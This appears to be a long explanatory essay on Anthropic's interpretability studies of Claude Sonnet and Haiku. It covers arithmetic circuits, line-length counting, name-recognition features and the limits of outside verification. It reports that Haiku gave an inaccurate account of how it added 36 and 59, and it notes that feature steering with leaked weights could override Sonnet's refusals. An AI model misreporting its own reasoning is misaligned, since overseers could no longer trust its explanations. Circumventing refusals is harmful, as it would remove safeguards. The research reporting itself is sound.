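
$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3, which is 4, or 2 + 4, which is 6. No feature can recognise a sum in general directly from the two numbers, so there has to be an intermediate step.

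The interventions mostly agree with the graph. Reversing the activity of the features for "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91. The particular wrong digits may not mean much. If Haiku were adding the remaining digit to itself, that would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Reversing the 6 + 9 lookup feature spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers. This fits the graph, because without the last digit Haiku would have only a rough idea of the size.

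This is closest to the bag of heuristics, as Ameisen and colleagues also conclude. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last few layers, and several parallel rules narrow it down before then. The helix isn't ruled out, because the last-digit features behave much like readings from a circle with period 10. But some important features respond to numbers that start with certain digits, and circles don't describe those features well. Transcoders divide activity into separate features, so they may favour an explanation made of separate rules. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

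The results from Haiku therefore confirm that language models do arithmetic with circuits unlike the method taught in school, and they add the lookup step to the earlier account. Like the school method, Haiku's method does use a memorised table for adding single digits. The Clock algorithm is still a good explanation of the network in which Nanda and colleagues found it, but it doesn't describe everything Haiku does. The 18-layer research model has the same arithmetic circuit structure as Haiku, so that structure doesn't require Haiku's size or post-training.

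### Adding outside arithmetic problems

Sonnet's feature for functions that add recognises addition, whereas Haiku's 6 + 9 feature helps carry it out. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature active even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, for example, one measurement begins at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where Haiku predicts that the measurement will end at minute 45.

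The 6 + 9 feature is also active in some academic citations. In one, Haiku has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal publishes one volume a year and began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contains features for journals founded around 1960 and several features from the simple addition problems. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is much better evidence than the strange wrong answers to 36 + 59, because the researchers could predict the new last digit from the feature's label.

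A sum can also be an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond when the expression has another step and help stop Haiku from answering too early. Researchers still don't know how Haiku recognises that it needs to add in so many contexts.

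When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph shows a different method. They had also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the difference. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, while training on predictions produced a different way of doing it. The model's explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of its internal mechanism, even for a sum this simple.

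### Counting the characters in a line

To decide where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, a model needs a count of the characters already on the current line. But Haiku receives tokens of varying length, not text laid out on a page. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) examines how Haiku solves this problem.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position on a curve in a space of only a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to help predict the line break. Individual features cover different stretches of the curve, and the researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

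A simple example shows why a curve can be more useful than a single direction. Suppose a model represented the count only by how far a vector extends in one direction. A feature that reads this direction and becomes more active as the count rises would respond more to 80 characters than to 40, so it couldn't pick out 40. Now suppose the counts lie along part of a circle, with count $c$ at angle $\theta_c$. A feature that points towards 40 matches each count by

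$$\cos(\theta_c - \theta_{40})$$

This is greatest at 40 and falls on both sides, so with a suitable threshold the feature is active only around 40.

Some open models appear to have features like this. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports autoencoder features whose activity rises and falls with position in the line. Automatically generated labels often missed the role of these features in counting, perhaps because explanations based on words overlook where the words are. T-Tech also found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks. HarmlessAI's partial replication, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), reports a result on open models that contradicts Anthropic's, so the details may vary between models.

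Much of the work on features assumes that each concept has its own direction. Studies of small models had already found evidence against the strongest form of this assumption. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite their helix and a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. The Haiku study confirms that a production model can also represent a quantity as a curve, which revises the single-direction assumption. That assumption still works well for many concepts, but it doesn't capture how the values of a quantity relate to one another.

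A feature dictionary that lists separate features for different line positions may be describing one variable in pieces, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many variables the model is tracking. The same could be true of Haiku's features for numbers "near 36" or "near 60". Nobody has shown that these lie on a curve in Haiku, but the helix found in open models makes it plausible.

### Names that Gemma recognises

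Single directions have worked better for detecting whether a model knows anything about a person or a film. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

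"Do I Know This Entity?" used public sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. It selected the features that best separated the two across all four categories (players, films, cities and songs), which ruled out any that recognised only basketball players. The best ones were in the middle layers. One is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

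The researchers then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about names it doesn't know. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer write in the unknown-name direction, it declined far less often. The unknown-name feature could also make the model decline a question about a well-known player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the residual stream vector.

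The unknown-name feature also affects how Gemma retrieves facts. Some of the model's attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been post-trained as a chat assistant. The features still affected whether the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that a model learns to distinguish familiar names while learning to predict text, and that post-training then builds on this ability to control when the model answers.

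### Haiku declines unless it recognises the name

Haiku's behaviour fits this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues chose a name that Haiku didn't know, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it guessed "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definite record of him.

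In the graph for the apology, features associated with sport push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. Features that are active in almost any chat activate this group, so Haiku appears to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen the group. These features seem to be on by default too, because a generic feature for first names helps to activate them.

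When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Haiku can then say "Basketball". Recognising a name therefore helps Haiku find the fact and also keeps the "can't answer" features from blocking the answer.

Changing the features partly confirmed this. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although steering a similar feature had this effect in Gemma. The other interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity,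 so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism can fail when Haiku recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic, Haiku said it couldn't name one with confidence.

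Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were weakly active on Karpathy's name and inhibited the features that would have made Haiku decline. Haiku did decline when the researchers suppressed these known-answer and known-entity features, though the suppression again had to be strong. In the question about Batson, activating the known-answer features made Haiku invent an answer. Haiku therefore seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. One example can't show how many of Haiku's false statements have this cause.

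A model may need separate signals for recognising a name and for knowing a particular fact about it. In the 2-billion-parameter version of the original Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more active before wrong answers. It also responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, which is better than chance but well short of a reliable warning.

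The Haiku results confirm the small-model finding that models have features for names they know, and that these features affect whether the model answers. They also show that the features can work by suppressing a default tendency to decline. Since Gemma has similar features at 2 billion parameters, recognising a name doesn't require a production model. The default probably comes from post-training, because features for the chat format activate it and Haiku guessed freely without that format.

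## What outsiders can and cannot verify

Only Anthropic can change a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so every intervention on these models comes from the company that made them. Even an honest team can mislabel a feature, or show one prompt that worked and leave out five that didn't. Other researchers normally catch such errors by repeating the experiment, but they can't do that here.

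### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The Sonnet study gives the formulas and main settings for the autoencoders, examples of text for the features it discusses, and Sonnet's answers with and without steering. Each feature has an identifier, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge, where "34M" identifies the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues print passages from among the 20 that activate the feature most, and the identifier links to a larger random sample. The random sample is better for checking a label, because a feature can seem to fit its label if you read only its strongest examples. The researchers left out the link for one feature, active on text about drugs, violence and abuse, because the examples were too unpleasant.

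*Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't report Sonnet's size. It omits the units from some plots, so a reader can see the shape of a curve but not the amounts. It also uses a simplified tokenizer in place of Sonnet's own.

For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues published an interactive attribution graph with each case study. Readers can follow the edges between features, read text that activates each feature, and see nodes that the simplified diagrams leave out. But the researchers edited these graphs to make them easier to explore. They added an extra pruning step and tagged certain nodes to keep them from being removed. They also merged all the error nodes at each token into one, so readers can see that something is unexplained at a token but not at which layer. A node's height shows the length of the longest path to it from the prompt, not its layer, so the layout doesn't show whether Haiku identifies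 Texas early or late. That timing seemed to matter in the open models that "hop too late".

Ameisen and colleagues added pseudocode for the pruning, advice on training transcoders, and the code for the graph viewer, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The public viewer is a simplified version of the one the team uses.

Anthropic has not released the weights of either model, their recorded activity, or the trained dictionaries and transcoders. Outsiders can read the published examples for the Golden Gate feature, but they cannot test whether it activates on a new sentence.

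### What a sceptic can check

How much a sceptic can check depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | What public material allows | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a certain answer | Customers could test this until Anthropic retired the model | The published answer |
| A feature represents a concept | Comparing the label with the published text | How the feature responds to other text |
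| Steering changes the output | Judging whether the printed output shows the change | How many attempts it took, and how typical the output is |
| A graph shows certain steps | Relabelling and regrouping the features, and following the paths | The transcoder, and whatever the pruning removed |
| A summary figure, such as 65% of variance explained | Checking that the definition makes sense | The measurement |
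| The graphs give insight into about a quarter of prompts | Almost nothing | The failed prompts, and what counted as insight |

Outsiders can only partly check one of the steering results. Templeton and colleagues set Sonnet's insecure-code feature to five times its maximum and had the model complete a short C program that copies "Hello, World!" into a new block of memory. The phrase has 13 characters and C adds an end marker, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Sonnet's code reserved 14 bytes without steering, but with steering it reserved 13 and never released the memory. Any C programmer can confirm that both are bugs, but can't find out how often the steered model makes these mistakes or whether the researchers tried other programs first.

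The paper includes the scale that Claude 3 Opus used to rate Sonnet's features, so outsiders could also repeat some of the scoring by applying that scale to the published samples, either themselves or with another model. This would test the ratings, but not whether a feature fails to activate on text where it should.

The largest gap for outsiders is the failed prompts. The Haiku case studies are all successes, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as "satisfying insight". They say the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this assessment subjective and note that they didn't preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

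Unreported attempts can make a weak result look strong. Suppose an intervention has a 5% chance of producing the predicted change by luck. If a team tries five independent settings and reports the best one, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

This example is invented, and it would be unfair to apply it to the clearest Haiku results, because Haiku is very unlikely to answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas by luck. The problem is more serious for small effects, such as a modest fall in a feature's activity, especially since the team usually tries several layer ranges and uses the one with the largest effect.

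The public record is better for 18L, the 18-layer research model, than for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues scored their 18L graphs on 260 prompts drawn from a public text collection, and published a random sample of the prompts with their graphs. One prompt is a fragment of film dialogue that ends in "Good", where the next word is "luck". Readers can open these graphs and judge how many are easy to interpret. There is no comparable random sample for Haiku.

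The published list of basic prompts used to develop the method includes ones about Michael Jordan's sport and the opposite of "small". Both reappear in the Haiku study, where they test the method on a new model but not on a new kind of question.

### Outside review

Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on an early version of the Haiku paper, and Ameisen and colleagues thank the same 35. Some work at Anthropic, but the list also includes the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda, who replicated the one-layer results, and Yaniv Nikankin, first author of the "bag of heuristics" study of arithmetic. So at least some of these readers knew the earlier findings well enough to object if the paper misrepresented them.

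The acknowledgements mention comments on a manuscript, but not access to the model or its transcoder. People who read only the manuscript can spot a missing control or a conclusion that goes too far, but they can't check whether the numbers are right.

Neither Claude paper appears to have been through formal peer review. The recommended citation for the Haiku paper lists only *Transformer Circuits*, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, and the 2026 reissue of the Sonnet paper lists no journal or conference. Review might have made the researchers report more about their failures, but referees usually work from the manuscript, so it wouldn't have replaced an independent experiment.

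### Both models have been retired

Until recently, outsiders could at least check the two models' outputs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates of 21 July 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 19 February 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Requests to retired models fail on the platforms Anthropic runs, so customers had 14 months after the Sonnet study, and just under 11 months after the Haiku study, to compare the published answers with the ones they got themselves. They normally had to use the chat format, whereas many of the published prompts are bare text, such as "calc: 36+59=".

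Some partners set their own retirement dates, so a model can stay available on their platforms a little longer than on Anthropic's. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists a shutdown date of 23 August 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is older than the model in these studies. That is four months after Anthropic's own shutdown date.

Newer Claude models are no substitute, because they may work differently. Anthropic also no longer lets customers change the temperature, or randomness, of its newest models. Lindsey and colleagues produced the "rabbit" couplet by taking the most likely token at each step, which corresponds to a temperature of zero.

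Anthropic accepts that retiring models hinders research. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It said it can't keep every model available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date.

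Claude Opus 3 has been the one exception. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates its retirement to 5 January 2026, but the news site The Decoder reports that the company spared it from a complete shutdown, partly because it was popular. Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models. Opus 3, which rated Sonnet's features, has outlasted Sonnet.

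The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would end if the company shut down. He suggests Anthropic could also commit to having someone else take over the weights until it is safe to release them.

The promise has two further gaps for anyone who wants to check the interpretability studies. It covers weights but doesn't mention dictionaries or transcoders. If Anthropic lost Sonnet's dictionaries, someone with the weights could train new ones, but as Paulo and Belrose found in open models, a second run can produce many features that differ from the first run's. It also covers only models that Anthropic has released or will use significantly inside the company. That doesn't clearly include 18L, the model used for most measurements of how well attribution graphs work.

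### Looking for the same mechanisms in open models

Since outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, they look for the same mechanisms in models with public weights. This indirect replication has become much easier since the Haiku study came out. In 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for building attribution graphs of open models, and people can make and explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for studying features. That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups published a joint report on what they had learned from such graphs.

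Researchers can also use features that others have trained. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version. Ma and Rui found rhyme information at the newline in that model, so researchers could now search the model for features that represent a planned word.

Training a cross-layer transcoder from scratch is harder. Each feature needs a set of output weights for every layer it writes to, so in a model with $L$ layers, a feature in the first layer needs $L$ sets and a feature in the last layer needs one. The average is about $L/2$, so a transcoder for a 26-layer model has roughly 13 times as many output weights as separate transcoders for each layer with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues say groups with fewer resources could get useful results from separate transcoders or even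 from the model's own neurons.

On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues describe the circuits in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B as "very similar", and they repeated their analysis on Qwen3 32B. The Llama result shows that a language model can learn to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin within a single prediction. Arora and colleagues traced neurons instead of using a transcoder, so the same flaw in a tool is unlikely to affect both results.

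The Llama result still doesn't show that Haiku works this way. If researchers found the two-step route in nine out of ten open models, it would be reasonable to expect it in Haiku, but that would be just as reasonable if Anthropic had never studied Haiku. Results from open models can make Anthropic's claim more plausible, but they don't verify its experiment. They also can't confirm figures specific to Haiku, such as the 70% of poems that ended in the injected word.

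People who look for a published mechanism also know what they hope to find. Automatic labelling reduces this problem, but it can bring back the dependence on closed models. Arora and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, to describe which words a group of neurons promotes. Their code and the Llama weights are public, but other researchers will no longer be able to repeat that step exactly if Anthropic retires Haiku 4.5.

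A failed match is harder to interpret. The open model may lack the mechanism because it is smaller or was trained differently, it may have the mechanism in a form the tool can't detect, or the researchers may have trained the tool badly. Ameisen and colleagues found that a transcoder performs significantly worse if the training tokens aren't shuffled. A group that skipped this step might find no "rabbit" feature and wrongly conclude that its model doesn't plan.

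The result can also depend on which models are tested. Ma and Rui tested 14 open models and found only one that used the newline to any meaningful extent. Without that model, their study would have looked like a clear failure to replicate the Haiku result.

A failed search is more informative if the researchers can show what it would have detected. Jacopin estimated that his experiment on Gemma 2 2B would have detected a plan at the newline even if only 1.4% of lines had one. But even a sensitive search of Gemma can't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku.

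### Why Anthropic keeps its models closed

Templeton and colleagues say Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Their scam-email experiment shows why safety is a concern. Anyone with the weights and a labelled dictionary could override Sonnet's refusals in the same way, and Anthropic couldn't take the weights back once they were public. The competitive reason is that rivals could copy the model or learn how it was built.

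Critics answer that there are options between secrecy and full release. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see inside a model, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit the risk of leaks. The two reasons also don't apply equally to everything Anthropic has withheld. A list of prompts on which the graphs failed would help a criminal or a competitor very little. The competitive reason should also weaken as the models age, and Anthropic no longer sells either one.

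Dictionaries are a harder case, because they would reveal something about Sonnet's size. Each feature's direction is a list of numbers as long as the residual stream is wide, so anyone could read off the width. Even the model's full list of scores for the next token would give it away. Ignoring a possible constant, these scores are

$$\mathbf{s} = U\mathbf{h}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the final residual stream vector, with $d$ numbers, and $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same $d$ numbers. If someone collects the scores for more and more prompts, the number of independent directions among them stops growing at $d$. A company that wants to hide the size of its model therefore has a reason to return only a few scores, or just the text.

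### Access that would settle more

Anthropic could let outsiders run interventions without giving them the weights. A researcher would submit a prompt, choose a feature and a value, and receive the model's answer. They could then repeat the Texas swap with cities they chose, set features to zero instead of to large negative values, and use random features as a control. The company could exclude dangerous features and limit the number of requests.

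Anthropic set a small precedent for outside access in May 2024, when it briefly let the public chat with a version of Sonnet whose Golden Gate feature it had turned up. Users could see that the steering worked, but they couldn't choose another feature or change the strength. Even with a more flexible service, they would have to trust that Anthropic was running the intervention they had asked for.

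Auditors inside the company could check more, including the code, the original measurements and the records of failed attempts. They could also train a second dictionary for Sonnet from a different random starting point and count how many features reappear. The public would then have to trust the auditors instead of Anthropic, so it would matter who pays them and whether they can publish what they find.

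In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This will help with findings like those on Haiku only if the evaluators can read and change a model's internal activity. If they can only send it prompts, they can test its behaviour but not an explanation of what causes it.

Preregistration would improve the evidence even if no outsider had access to the model. Other researchers could write several hundred two-step questions and first lines of couplets, and decide in advance which features to change, how strongly, and what would count as success. Anthropic would then run the experiments and publish every result. This would prevent the company from choosing the best prompts or settings afterwards, though readers would still rely on it to report the results accurately.

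The easiest improvement would be to publish full counts of successes and failures, with the reason for each failure. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. If that means 5 poems out of 10, and the poems were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, the range would be 40% to 60%.
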